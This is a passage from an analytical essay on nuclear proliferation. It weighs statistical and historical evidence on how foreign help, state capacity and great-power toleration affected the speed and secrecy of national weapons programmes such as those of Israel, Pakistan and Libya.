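| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | Succeeded |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | 13 | Abandoned |
| Brazil | 1978 | 12 | Abandoned |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | Succeeded |
| Iraq | 1982 | 9 | Abandoned |
| Iran | 1985 | 26 so far | Unresolved when he wrote |
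| Syria | 2001 | 6 | Abandoned |

This is the opposite of what one would expect if the bomb were simply getting easier to build. Most of the later states had run a research reactor for years before they started their weapons programmes. Hymans thinks the explanation lies in how governments treat their scientists. A weapons project needs many technical workers to be careful and motivated for years, and they work best when leaders respect their professional judgement. Where state institutions are weak, a ruler can override that judgement and so spoil his own project.

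The average of 17 years comes from only three projects, which took 5, 18 and 29 years, and two of the finishing dates are open to argument. Hymans ends North Korea's project in 2009 because he counts its 2006 test as a failure, and Pakistan could probably have assembled a weapon in 1985. Using 2006 and 1985 instead lowers the average to about 15 years, which is still twice the earlier figure.

A bigger problem is that five of the seven early projects belonged to the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The other two belonged to Israel and India, and took 15 and 10 years on his count. Small or poor states after 1970 were therefore only a little slower than those before it. The fall in the success rate is more striking, and much harder to explain by which states were trying.

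Libya fits Hymans's account fairly well. It reorganised the bodies in charge of the programme several times between 1986 and 2003, and told inspectors that it had lost many of its records as a result. North Korea, a very personal dictatorship, also fits because it took 29 years, but it shows that a badly run state can eventually succeed. Syria hardly fits at all, since nothing known about the reactor suggests that political interference delayed it.

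### Weak states and absorptive capacity

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who has studied the Iraqi and Libyan programmes, puts more weight on state capacity. Muammar Gaddafi had deliberately dismantled much of Libya's administration, which left few competent officials to supervise scientists or notice that a project was making no progress. On this view, the lack of oversight hurt Libya's programme more than Gaddafi's interference did.

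Such a state has little absorptive capacity, meaning the ability to put imported technology to use. This explanation can become circular if the only evidence of low capacity is that the programme failed. In Libya's case, some evidence predates the failure, because a Libyan official judged in 1984 that the country could not use what Khan was offering.

Libya progressed more slowly than Pakistan, which worked from designs of the same Dutch origin. Pakistani engineers enriched their first uranium within about three years of getting the drawings. Libya started further ahead, with 20 assembled machines in 1997, but three years later it had successfully tested just one of them, without any uranium inside. Pakistan had Khan himself and many more trained engineers to learn from him.

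Iraq is a less convincing example of weak capacity. Despite its failures with enrichment, it had a large technical workforce and was still making progress when the 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended the work. It might have needed only a few more years to succeed.

Syria is the best evidence against relying on this explanation. Its government told the IAEA that it had too few skilled people to have built a reactor, but it had nearly finished one. A patron that brings its own specialists can make up for much of what the recipient lacks, at least when they are building something they have built before. It is less clear whether Syria could have run the reactor for years or reprocessed its fuel.

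A state's capacity to absorb technology can also grow. In 1987 Iran was fighting a long war with Iraq and had no experience with centrifuges. Two decades later it could build and run them in large numbers. A state that absorbs technology slowly will still absorb it if its leaders keep funding the programme and nobody interrupts it.

### Can help slow a programme down?

*Ringing In Proliferation* (Montgomery, 2005) found that Iran, North Korea and Libya had not cut their development times significantly. Montgomery later argued that help can impede a programme. A state that expects to buy what it needs may not learn to make it, and it may choose a technology because someone is selling it rather than because its engineers can handle it.

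Libya largely fits this argument. It ordered thousands of advanced centrifuges before it had a working cascade of the simpler ones, and it never learned to make rotors, so it depended on a delivery that did not come. A state that had to build each machine itself would have found out much sooner what it could not do.

Iran spent years waiting for China to build the conversion plant, then had to build it itself. It also based its programme on the P-1, an old centrifuge that breaks down often, and kept using it in large numbers long after developing better ones. Iran might have moved faster had it planned from the start to build the plant itself, or chosen a different centrifuge.

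But that only shows that Iran could have made better use of its help. The help slowed Iran down only if Iran would otherwise have enriched uranium before 2006. That seems unlikely for a country starting from nothing in 1987, given how long centrifuges had taken the Europeans. Help probably didn't slow Libya down either, since it spent about a decade developing a centrifuge with one foreign expert and made no progress. Without Khan, Libya would almost certainly have been further from a bomb in 2003, though it would also have wasted less money. So these two cases support the claim that help can disappoint, but they offer little support for the stronger claim that both states would have been better off without it.

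### Interrupted, or half-hearted?

Outside force or pressure helped end at least four of the six abandoned projects on Hymans's list. Israel bombed Syria's reactor, a war and inspectors stopped Iraq, American pressure ended South Korea's project, and Libya gave up its equipment in a deal with Britain and the United States. One could conclude that these states failed because outsiders stopped them, and that how they managed their projects had little to do with it.

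This is probably right for Syria, with the caveat about reprocessing. But one interruption may not be enough to stop a programme, since Iraq resumed work after Israel bombed its Osiraq reactor in 1981. Interruption explains only part of Libya's delay. The embargo delayed Libya by perhaps three years in the early 1990s, but its technicians had failed to make a working centrifuge in the decade before, and they made slow progress after 1995 even though the network was delivering again.

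Slower programmes are also more likely to be stopped from outside. Suppose a secret programme runs a 5 percent risk each year that another state discovers and stops it. A programme that needs seven years then has about a 70 percent chance of finishing (0.95 to the power of 7), while one that needs 17 years has about a 42 percent chance. If poor management caused the delay, it gave other states ten more years to end the programme by bombing or diplomacy. This is a reason to take Hymans seriously even where the immediate cause of failure was an air strike.

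Political commitment is harder to measure. Hymans answers the charge that failed states "didn't really mean it" by limiting his list to states that made a definite decision to pursue the bomb. He adds that France tested a bomb within six years of deciding to, even though several prime ministers tried to shelve the decision during that time. That is a good reply, but French scientists could keep working through the indecision because they had an established institution around them, which Libya's scientists lacked. Gaddafi turned down one offer, accepted another, let the programme lapse and revived it, and by 2003 had come to see the weapons as a liability. Indecision by leaders may do much more damage in a weak state.

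North Korea is the strongest evidence that commitment matters. It endured sanctions and isolation that would have given most governments a reason to stop, left the NPT, and tested again after its first test failed. It also had China's protection, and no state bombed Yongbyon as Israel bombed al-Kibar, although the two reactors were similar in type and size. Commitment and protection allowed North Korea to keep going for the 29 years it needed.

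## What do comparisons across many countries show?

Political scientists have compared all countries, aided and unaided, over half a century to learn what foreign help usually does. A few histories can't establish this, because Israel, Libya and North Korea differed in much besides the help they got. The researchers found that states with sensitive assistance were several times more likely to get the bomb in any given year than similar states without it. They still disagree about whether civil nuclear help had the same effect. The number of years saved also can't be read directly from a higher yearly chance of getting the bomb.

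### Twelve recipients

Kroenig lists twelve states that received sensitive assistance between 1945 and 2000.

| Recipient | First help | Supplier | Kind of help | Bomb by 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1958 | Soviet Union | Reprocessing, enrichment | Yes |
| Israel | 1959 | France | Reprocessing, weapon design | Yes |
| Japan | 1971 | France | Reprocessing | No |
| Pakistan | 1974 | France, China | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design | Yes |
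| Taiwan | 1975 | France | Reprocessing | No |
| Iraq | 1976 | Italy | Reprocessing | No |
| Brazil | 1979 | Germany | Reprocessing, enrichment | No |
| Egypt | 1980 | France | Reprocessing | No |
| Iran | 1984 | China, Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment | No |
| Algeria | 1986 | China | Reprocessing | No |
| Libya | 1997 | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design | No |
| North Korea | 1997 | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment | No |

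The states that received sensitive assistance spent a combined total of roughly 200 years between first getting help and either building their first bomb or reaching the end of 2000. Three of them built a bomb in that time, a rate of about 1.5 percent a year. Among states without sensitive assistance, six built a bomb in about 5,700 combined years, or about 0.1 percent a year.

That is roughly a fourteenfold difference, but the comparison is crude because most of the 5,700 years belong to countries that never tried to build a bomb, many of which could not have built one. A fairer test would compare the recipients with states that were about as rich, industrialised and threatened, which is what Kroenig set out to do.

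### What a hazard rate measures

Kroenig's method estimates a hazard rate, which here is the chance that a state without the bomb gets it in a given year. If this chance stays at 4 percent every year, the average wait is 25 years (1 divided by 0.04). If help doubles the rate to 8 percent, the average wait falls by half, to 12.5 years.

The time taken would vary widely around the average. With a 4 percent chance each year, half of such states would have the bomb within about 17 years, but 13 percent would still not have it after 50.

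In the type of model Kroenig used, the Cox proportional-hazards model, help multiplies the rate by a constant factor:

rate with help = rate without help × e^b

The researcher estimates b from the data and does not need to know the underlying rate. Kroenig's main estimate of b was 2.093, which gives a factor of about 8.1. He reports this as an increase of 711 percent. He also ran the comparison in other ways:

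| Comparison | Countries | Estimated factor | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help alone, ignoring other differences | 156 | 28 | 4 to 180 |
| Allowing for wealth, industry, rivals, allies, democracy and trade | 156 | 8 | 2.3 to 28 |
| The same, among states with weapons programmes | 18 | 4.4 | 1.1 to 17 |
| Recipients matched with similar unaided states | 48 | 13 | 1.7 to 96 |

The ranges follow from the standard errors Kroenig published. All four are very wide, but they exclude a factor of one, which would mean no effect. The third row is the most relevant to a secret programme because it leaves out countries that were not trying, and the lower end of its range is only about a 12 percent rise in the yearly chance.

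Domestic industry mattered even more than foreign help in these estimates. States that made their own steel and had more than 5,000 megawatts of generating capacity were about 31 times as likely to get the bomb in a given year as otherwise similar states below that threshold. This fits the case of Libya, which had suppliers but little industry and never got the bomb.

### Why a higher rate is not the same as time saved

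Using the formula for the average wait to turn Kroenig's factor into years gives an absurd answer, because it treats countries that did not want a bomb as if they were working on one very slowly. The raw rate for unaided states is about 0.1 percent a year, which implies an average wait of 1,000 years. Multiplying the rate by eight would cut the wait to 125 years, so help would appear to save 875 years.

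Using only states with weapons programmes is more sensible, but the answer still depends heavily on the starting rate. Suppose an unaided programme has a 4 percent chance of success each year, again an invented figure. Under Kroenig's central estimate of 4.4, help would raise that chance to about 17.5 percent and shorten the average wait from 25 years to just under six, saving about 19. Help would save about three years at the bottom of his range and about 23 at the top. If the starting rate were 10 percent, help would save under eight years at the central estimate.

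A deeper problem is that help can raise the rate of success without making any programme faster. Suppose that 20 of 100 unaided programmes produce a bomb in their tenth year and the other 80 never do. Of 100 aided programmes, 40 succeed, also in their tenth year. Help has doubled the chance of success in year ten, but the programmes that would have succeeded anyway finish no earlier. The other 20 would never have produced a bomb without help, so the time it saved them is undefined.

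In another imaginary group, all the programmes succeed, but the aided ones take ten years and the unaided ones fifteen, so help saves exactly five years. A Cox model would show that help raises the rate in both groups, but the factor alone would not distinguish the two cases.

The model also uses only the order in which states got the bomb and which states were still without one each time, not how long the gaps between successes were. If every programme since 1945 had taken exactly twice as long, with help arriving twice as late, the estimated factor would be the same.

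This explains why Kroenig's finding held when he tried other dates for states' first weapons. He admits that these dates take some guesswork when a state did not test. Moving Pakistan's first weapon from 1990 to 1985 shortens its programme by five years but barely changes the order of events. A finding about risk can therefore be robust to disputed dates and still be of little use for measuring how long a programme takes.

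A state's yearly chance of getting a bomb changes as construction proceeds, so a constant chance describes it poorly. A state that has just begun digging its reactor's foundations has almost no chance of a bomb that year, whoever is helping. Its chance rises sharply once the slowest task on the critical path is nearly done. The Cox model allows the underlying rate to change over time, but it assumes that help multiplies that rate by the same factor throughout. Ready-made bomb fuel and a promise to build a reactor would have very different effects in the first few years.

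### Does civil help have the same effect?

Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* links even civil help such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor to the bomb. Fuhrmann argues that civil help makes a weapons programme cheaper, so a government that later faces a serious threat is more tempted to start one. He advised the United States and other suppliers to reconsider their civil nuclear exports.

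Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reached a similar conclusion in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) about the IAEA, which gives its members technical help as well as inspecting them. They linked the agency's aid on the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enrichment and reprocessing, to a higher likelihood of weapons activity. But a government already considering a bomb has a reason to ask for help with the fuel cycle in particular, which could also explain the result.

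In his own test of reactor aid, however, Kroenig found that states that had received help building a research or power reactor were, if anything, less likely to get the bomb. The difference was statistically significant in some versions of the model. He suggested that the NPT bargain might be working, with states giving up the weapons option in return for civil technology.

In 2010 Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues debated the finding with Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. They disagreed partly about what to count, as Fuhrmann counted agreements while Kroenig asked whether a state had ever had help building a reactor. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, reports that more than twenty countries signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. Such an agreement may be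 a better sign of a government's interest in nuclear technology than of any technology it received.

Miller used a third measure, which was whether a country had a power reactor running or under construction. From 1954 to 2000 the results depended on which of these he chose:

| Country's situation | Chance of starting a weapons programme that year |
|---|---|
| No power reactor running | 0.25 percent |
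| Power reactor running | 0.17 percent |
| No power reactor running or under construction | 0.20 percent |
| Power reactor running or under construction | 0.51 percent |

The last two rows seem to support Fuhrmann, because the chance more than doubles. But the 0.51 percent represents only four weapons programmes in 780 yearly observations. One was Iran's, which began while the war with Iraq had halted construction of its power reactor. Without Iran, the figure would be about 0.38 percent.

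Once Miller allowed for wealth and industry, the difference shrank to almost nothing. None of the nine main versions of his model showed a statistically significant effect in either direction. He concedes that states start weapons programmes so rarely that his tests have little power to detect an effect. The results don't support the idea that power reactors commonly lead to bombs, but they don't rule out a modest increase in risk.

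Miller accepts that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but he thinks politics cancels out much of the advantage. A country building reactors attracts foreign intelligence services and inspectors, and comes to depend on imported fuel and equipment that suppliers can withhold. He calls his evidence for these mechanisms preliminary. If he is right, civil help could shorten the technical work and still leave a state less likely to finish a bomb, which would also explain how Kroenig could find a negative effect.

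### India's Canadian reactor

India's first bomb is the clearest case of civil nuclear help being used for weapons. In the mid-1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States provided heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. The reactor started up in 1960. Indian engineers separated plutonium from its fuel in their own plant, and in May 1974 India used some of that plutonium in a nuclear test, which it described as a peaceful explosion.

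By Hymans's count, India's weapons project took ten years, which puts its start in about 1964. The reactor had already been running for four years by then. Measuring from 1964 therefore leaves out the years of work the Canadians had already done and makes India's programme look quick.

The time saved was probably shorter than that head start. If India had begun a similar reactor of its own in 1964 and had needed six years, as French firms did at Dimona, the reactor would have been running in 1970, and India might still have had enough plutonium for a test in 1974. If construction had taken ten years, the test would probably have been delayed by two or three years. The delay could have been longer, because many of the engineers who would have built an Indian reactor gained their experience on the Canadian one.

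India also shows how much the findings depend on the definition of assistance. Kroenig does not count reactors as sensitive assistance, so in his data India got the bomb without help. This makes unaided states look more successful than they were and understates the effect of foreign help. Miller leaves out research reactors because he wanted to study electricity programmes. Of the three, only Fuhrmann's measure includes Canada's help to India, and his two case studies were India and Pakistan.

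Suppliers have since made this route harder. In 1978 the United States began requiring buyers of its nuclear exports to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those they had built themselves. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, adopted the same rule in 1992. The average effect of civil help between 1950 and 2000 may be a poor guide to its effect today, because for much of that period a recipient could keep part of its programme hidden from inspectors without breaking any rule.

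### Nine bombs and many codings

Statistical studies of which states acquire nuclear weapons all rely on nine successes before 2000, and Kroenig's estimate of the effect of help depends mostly on China, Israel and Pakistan. His result held when he removed any one of the three, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when he removed any two. As he noted, this is unsurprising because only one aided success would be left. But it also means that reassessing two cases could overturn the finding, even though it is based on 5,901 observations.

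Some of those histories are debatable. Kroenig dates foreign help to Pakistan from 1974 because of the unfinished French plant, which contributed nothing to Pakistan's first bomb. He also credits France with giving Israel a weapon design, although the French officials whom Cohen interviewed knew of no such transfer. Both states clearly had other help, so neither point changes their yes-or-no coding.

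Egypt is harder to classify. Kroenig discusses it as a country that failed because it could not find a substantial supplier, since the Soviet Union and China both turned it down. Yet he also lists it among the twelve recipients because France helped it with reprocessing in 1980. The list also includes Iraq and Taiwan, which he says received little help. Because the measure has only two values, it treats French help to Egypt as equal to the Soviet equipment at Lanzhou. If weak help does less than strong help, as one would expect, combining them probably understates the effect of strong help.

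Montgomery and Sagan (2009) criticised this kind of research in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, published in the same journal issue as Kroenig's article. They complained that programmes have ambiguous start and finish dates, and that researchers seldom check whether other dates would change their findings. They also thought that many studies used poor proxies for things that are hard to measure, left out prestige and bureaucratic power, and chose data sets for convenience. Kroenig did test other finish dates, so the first complaint applies less to him than to some others. The complaint about proxies is harder to answer, because nobody has a good yearly measure of how badly a government wants the bomb.

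In 2016 the political scientist Mark Bell tested published explanations of proliferation. One way to do this is to build a model on some cases and check whether it predicts others. According to Solingen, in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies?*, most of the studies failed to predict cases outside their data and only weakly explained those within it. Solingen and a co-author accepted that the findings were tentative but thought that most specialists already knew this.

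Poor prediction is a strong reason not to use these models to forecast which country will get the bomb next, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that help matters. Bell's results are consistent with help having a large effect that is useless for prediction. Even if sensitive assistance multiplies the risk by eight, an aided state has only about a 1.5 percent chance of getting the bomb in an average year. The best forecast for any such state is therefore that it won't get the bomb that year, and the same forecast for every country in every year would be right more than 99.8 percent of the time.

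Researchers studying the NPT's effect face a similar problem. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* cites a tally by Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu of 13 quantitative studies. Six found less proliferation among the treaty's members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. All 13 covered much the same few weapons programmes, so differences in method were enough to change the answer.

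### Did patrons choose states that would have succeeded anyway?

Patrons choose which states to help. If they mostly chose determined and capable ones, those states might have succeeded nearly as often without help, and Kroenig's factor would be too high.

The states that received help differed from other states in two ways that make a bomb more likely, with or without help from another state. In Kroenig's data, recipients were above his threshold for industrial capacity in 75 percent of their years, compared with 23 percent for other states. They had a long-running rivalry with another country in 76 percent of their years, compared with 27 percent for other states.

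Kroenig's research on suppliers helps to explain the pattern. *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) found that a government's strategic position predicts whether it will give sensitive assistance, and that economic motives do not. Help is more likely when the supplier and recipient share an enemy, and that enemy also gives the recipient a reason to want the bomb. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* likewise found that strategic interests shape civil nuclear cooperation, so the same doubt applies to his results.

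Kroenig tried to deal with this by matching each year of an aided state with a year of an unaided state that resembled it in wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, form of government and trade. After matching, the two groups were very similar in industrial capacity (75 and 73 percent) and in rivalry (77 and 74 percent). The estimated effect of help rose to a factor of about 13, and he concluded that ignoring selection probably makes help look less important than it is.

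This is a good answer for the differences he could measure, but it does not deal with determination, which is the most worrying one. Peres spent two years persuading French politicians to help Israel, and a government that goes to such lengths is probably more committed than one matched to it on income and number of enemies. The third row of Kroenig's results comes closer to accounting for determination, because all 18 countries in it had weapons programmes. There the factor falls from 8 to 4.4, as one would expect if determination explained part of the larger figure. However, the ranges overlap so much that the fall could be chance. Having a programme is also weak evidence of determination, since even Libya had one.

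Selection can also work in the opposite direction, because states that can manage alone have less reason to seek help. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp argues from the history of centrifuges that states have developed them with little outside help, and that export controls are therefore a weak barrier. If he is right, some of the unaided states in these comparisons went without help because they did not need it. Comparing them with the recipients would understate how much help benefited the recipients.

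Kemp's argument also implies that the more easily a state could have built centrifuges by itself, the fewer years stolen or donated drawings can have saved it. But Pakistan took about eight years to get from a working centrifuge to a plant with thousands of them. Even a state that could develop the machine alone might therefore save years if a patron supplied parts in bulk or showed it how to run the plant. And some states can't develop a working centrifuge at all, as Libya's decade of failure with a foreign expert shows.

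Using Hymans's figures to compare how long successful programmes took would avoid hazard rates, but not selection bias. States with less industry and fewer specialists take longer, and they are also the most likely to seek help from another state. South Africa, which is not on Kroenig's list of recipients, finished much faster than Pakistan, but this does not show that Pakistan would have been as fast as South Africa without China's help.

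## Why do states help, and does help make a programme easier to hide?

States have usually given their most generous help to those that shared an enemy with them. This help could make a programme both easier and harder to hide. French engineers sped up construction at Israel's Dimona site, which gave outsiders less time to notice it, but also meant that more people could talk about it. The United States found out about the Israeli and Pakistani programmes well before either country had a bomb, and did not stop them. American toleration may therefore have mattered as much as the technology that Israel got from France and Pakistan got from China.

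### Kroenig's three conditions

A government that helps another to get the bomb is arming a state that might one day threaten it. Kroenig explains why a government would do this by asking who loses most when a new state gets nuclear weapons. A country strong enough to invade that state can no longer attack it or credibly threaten to. It may also get pulled into crises in the region, and its promises to protect the neighbours are worth less to them. A country too weak to invade has none of this to lose, and it gains if the new weapons constrain a stronger rival.

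Kroenig expects a state to be more likely to give nuclear help when it could not put troops in the recipient country and when the two face a common enemy. He expects it to be less likely to help when it relies on a superpower for its security, because superpowers have interests everywhere and press other states not to help. His data on transfers from 1951 to 2000 supported all three predictions. Members of the NPT were also less likely to help, according to Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008).

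France and Israel had a common enemy in Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, who was backing the rebels in French Algeria and was Israel's most powerful opponent. This also helps to explain why de Gaulle partly withdrew French help in 1960. Once he wanted peace in Algeria and better relations with Arab governments, he had less reason to arm Israel.

Kroenig's other two conditions fit France less well. It had landed troops in Egypt, which borders Israel, only a year before it signed the Dimona agreements, though it had to withdraw them. It also belonged to NATO and relied on the United States for protection against the Soviet Union, yet it helped Israel and hid this from Washington. Cohen and Burr recount that in November 1960 an official of the French atomic commission flatly denied to an American representative in Paris that it was helping Israel to build a power reactor. Less than a month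 later, Couve de Murville admitted to Herter that France had helped to build a copy of the Marcoule plant. A patron that depends on a superpower may therefore hide its help rather than refuse to give it.

China and Pakistan shared an enemy, India, and China did not rely on a superpower for its defence in the early 1980s. But China borders Pakistan, so whether it could project power there depends on how one judges an army's chances of invading across the Karakoram mountains.

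The Soviet Union's help to China is the hardest case for Kroenig's theory, because a superpower gave most of an enrichment plant to a country with which it shared a border thousands of kilometres long. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Kroenig's explanation is that Moscow wanted to limit the American role in Asia after a crisis over Taiwan. On this view, having a common enemy outweighed everything else. The theory explains the Soviet reversal in 1959 better than the original offer, since by then Moscow had test-ban talks to protect and an ally it could not control. It also correctly predicts that the United States would refuse Israel an uninspected reactor in 1956.

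### Commerce and superpower rivalry

France's later exports seem to have had more to do with finding customers. Kroenig's own list shows France helping Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan and Egypt with reprocessing between 1971 and 1980. France and Pakistan had no obvious common enemy, and Egypt had been the common enemy that first brought France and Israel together.

*Inter-Continental Rebellion* (2026), a study of Western nuclear exports to Asia in the 1970s, treats commerce and prestige as serious motives for suppliers. It finds that France kept to its own view of what it could export despite American pressure, while Canada restricted its exports more after India's 1974 nuclear test. But France's resistance had limits, since it eventually dropped the Pakistani plant.

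*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) gives the fullest commercial explanation. Suppliers compete for market share, so a buyer can play them off against one another to get better prices and looser conditions on use. The great powers try to stop dangerous sales, but do so badly when they are competing with each other. By Gheorghe's count, seven states got the bomb between 1945 and 1974, when the superpowers' rivalry was at its worst. Two more got it between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014.

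These numbers support her less than they seem to. She dates the free market in nuclear technology to the 1950s, but the United States and the Soviet Union had the bomb before then, and Britain tested one in 1952, when the market barely existed. She also argues that a buyer benefits from competition even when it negotiates with a single supplier, because the supplier knows others exist. This may be true of Israel, which had Norway as a possible fallback. But the argument makes it hard to think of a sale that would count against her theory.

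Rivalry can also make the superpowers more generous. Colgan and Miller (2019), in *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*, argue that Soviet attempts to shame the United States led it to launch Atoms for Peace, its programme for sharing civil nuclear technology. The Americans hoped to keep their client states loyal and win new ones. The Soviet Union then responded with its own programme, trying to offer more. Soon afterwards the two rivals worked together to create the IAEA, because both feared that sharing would weaken their hold over their own clients. They cooperated during a period of intense rivalry, when Gheorghe would expect cooperation to be difficult.

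Fuhrmann found that states give civil help for strategic reasons, such as strengthening allies and getting closer to their enemies' enemies. Democracies also give such help to other democracies.

Strategic motives probably explain the largest transfers, from the Soviet Union to China, France to Israel and China to Pakistan. Commercial motives explain more of the others. American officials thought North Korea had helped with Syria's reactor in exchange for cash, the motive Kroenig considers least important. That deal is not evidence against his statistical findings, because he does not count reactors as sensitive assistance and his data end in 2000. But it suggests that a poor, isolated patron may behave differently from France or China.

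### How the United States found Dimona

American diplomats first heard of Dimona two and a half years after work there began, although they had received useful clues much earlier. The table follows Cohen and Burr's account.

| Date | Clue | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| March 1958 | A newspaper report that France was supplying Israel with uranium | Bergmann told the American embassy that the French minister it quoted was wrong |
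| April 1958 | Bergmann mentioned plans for an "experimental" reactor | Analysts assumed he meant the small American one at Soreq |
| June 1959 | Norway told an American atomic energy official that it was selling heavy water to Israel | Senior officials did not see the memo until December 1960 |
| July 1960 | An employee of the company that installed the Soreq reactor heard that French staff were building a much larger one | The embassy reported it, and the CIA drew up questions |
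| November 1960 | Gomberg came back from Israel convinced that it had a large secret project | Officials questioned him within days |

The CIA's questions went out with only "routine" priority. In September 1960 the American ambassador, Ogden Reid, flew near the site in a helicopter and asked what it was. Addy Cohen, an Israeli treasury official, said it was a textile plant. He recalled in 2015 that he had made this up on the spot, though there was a textile plant near Dimona. Military attachés photographed the reactor's dome later that year. On 8 December American intelligence concluded that making plutonium for weapons was at least one major purpose of the site.

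An official inquiry blamed poor sharing of information. Others have suspected that sympathetic officials suppressed the reports, or that President Eisenhower chose not to look. Many of the papers are still secret, so nobody can rule out either suspicion, but the inquiry's explanation seems more likely. Senior officials were surprised and angry in private in December 1960, which would be surprising if there had been a policy of not looking, unless Eisenhower kept it from them.

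### Does help make a programme easier to hide?

Nearly all the clues in the table came through foreigners. A French minister talked to the press, and the Norwegian foreign ministry told an American official. The July 1960 report was about French workers on the site. If Israel had worked alone, it would have had fewer people to keep quiet and no partner government with its own reasons to talk.

The American reactor at Soreq both hid Dimona and helped to expose it. Cohen and Burr think Israel wanted this small civilian project partly as camouflage, and the project did mislead analysts in 1958. But it also brought in the American company whose employee passed on the first known report of Dimona. This fits Miller's argument that a civil nuclear energy programme makes a secret weapons programme alongside it more likely to be found.

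A second government that has something to lose from exposure can also help to keep a programme secret. French officials had reason to deny the project for as long as they could. Some British officials wanted to tell Washington about the heavy water, but their government did not. Norway feared that publicity would damage its standing and its business in the Middle East.

Help also shortens the time a programme must stay hidden. Dimona took about nine years from the start of construction to the first devices. If Israel alone would have needed 15 years, and an unaided programme ran a 10 percent risk of discovery each year, its chance of staying hidden throughout would have been about 21 percent (0.9 to the power of 15). A nine-year programme with a yearly risk of about 16 percent has the same chance, so help could raise the yearly risk by more than half without making discovery more likely overall.

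The figure of 10 percent is invented, and the calculation treats every year alike. In practice, an early discovery is more dangerous to a programme than a late one. With French help, Israel already had a reactor well under construction when the United States found out.

A patron can avoid most visible construction by supplying drawings or bomb fuel, since neither requires a new plant. Such help may still be discovered. American intelligence had obtained drawings of Pakistan's Chinese-influenced weapon designs by October 1982, about a year after the date Feroz Khan gives for the transfer. China's gift of uranium stayed secret much longer, and A. Q. Khan is still historians' main source for it. Syria's reactor stood in a disguised building, but the North Korean connection was one reason American officials became suspicious.

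### From inspection to toleration

Eisenhower had only weeks left in office when his government confronted Israel. His officials considered withholding economic aid but apparently never did. On 21 December 1960 Ben-Gurion told the Israeli parliament that Dimona was only for peaceful purposes. The Americans doubted this but did not challenge it in public.

*Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem*, by Cohen and Burr, describes how President Kennedy insisted on periodic inspections of Israel's reactor at Dimona. Israel let American scientists visit but kept the IAEA out. The scientists saw the reactor, but Israeli staff decided what else to show them. They did not find the underground reprocessing plant.

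The visits may even have left American intelligence less certain. In *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, Burr and Cohen (2024) report that a committee of American atomic intelligence specialists had stated in December 1960 that Dimona would include a reprocessing plant. Every later American report they know of, until the late 1960s, treated the question as unsettled. Inspectors who see only part of a site and find nothing can make a correct suspicion seem weaker, especially if their government would rather avoid a quarrel.

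President Johnson recognised that he had limited leverage and began to tolerate Israel's nuclear programme. In 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a secret understanding that Israel would keep its nuclear status undeclared and the United States would accept it. Ynet's *Declassified documents reveal when US learned Israel was inching toward nuclear bomb* describes this as a bilateral deal, made when Israel was already on the brink of a military capability. But Israel had assembled its first devices two years earlier, so the deal did not speed up their development. If American toleration sped up the first bomb, it must have done so through Johnson's reluctance to press harder between 1963 and 1967.

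### Sheltered pursuit

*Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw 2022), a review of Narang's book, explains what leads a state to what Narang calls sheltered pursuit. The state faces a serious threat, has no formal promise of protection from a great power, and has a domestic consensus for building the bomb. Outsiders could stop it by force or economic pressure. It can pursue the bomb under a major power's shelter if it is useful enough to that power for other reasons, but otherwise it has to hide the programme.

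American policy towards Pakistan is the clearest example. In April 1979 the Carter administration cut off most aid because of Pakistan's enrichment programme, as American law required. The Soviet army invaded Afghanistan that December, and Washington needed Pakistan as a route for supplying the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress allowed a six-year waiver of the law, and the Reagan administration put together a $3.2 billion package of military and economic aid.

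The Pressler amendment, which Congress passed in 1985, made aid to Pakistan depend on the president certifying each year that the country had no nuclear device. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush did so through 1989. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February of that year. In October 1990 Bush declined to certify and most of the aid stopped, but by then Pakistan could already assemble a weapon.

This protection was only partial. In the early 1980s American diplomats were still trying to cut off Pakistan's foreign suppliers while Congress was approving aid to the country. The protection also came with conditions. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable on Bargaining on Nuclear Tests* discusses a book by the historian Or Rabinowitz on agreements, some of them only implicit, that the United States reached with Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Pakistan put off testing while the aid lasted. American toleration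 may therefore have made it easier for Pakistan to build a first bomb but slowed its progress towards an arsenal that commanders trusted.

Switzer criticises Narang's theory as a rule of thumb that nobody can test statistically. The cases are also hard to classify. Narang counts Israel as sheltered, but it hid Dimona from the United States for nearly three years and then faced serious pressure from Kennedy. He counts South Africa as the only successful hider, but Rabinowitz lists it among the countries that reached an understanding with Washington. If Israel counted as a hider for its early years, hiding would look less hopeless than it does in Narang's tally of one success in ten.

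Sheltering is also hard to explain if a great power's ability to project force decides which programmes it opposes. Kroenig has compared this theory with a simpler one, that states mind less when their friends get the bomb. The United States could send troops almost anywhere, so by the first theory it should have firmly opposed the Israeli and Pakistani programmes. It objected to both, but gave way when it wanted something else from those countries more than it wanted to stop them. The simpler theory fits these two cases better.

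### Did protection save more time than technology?

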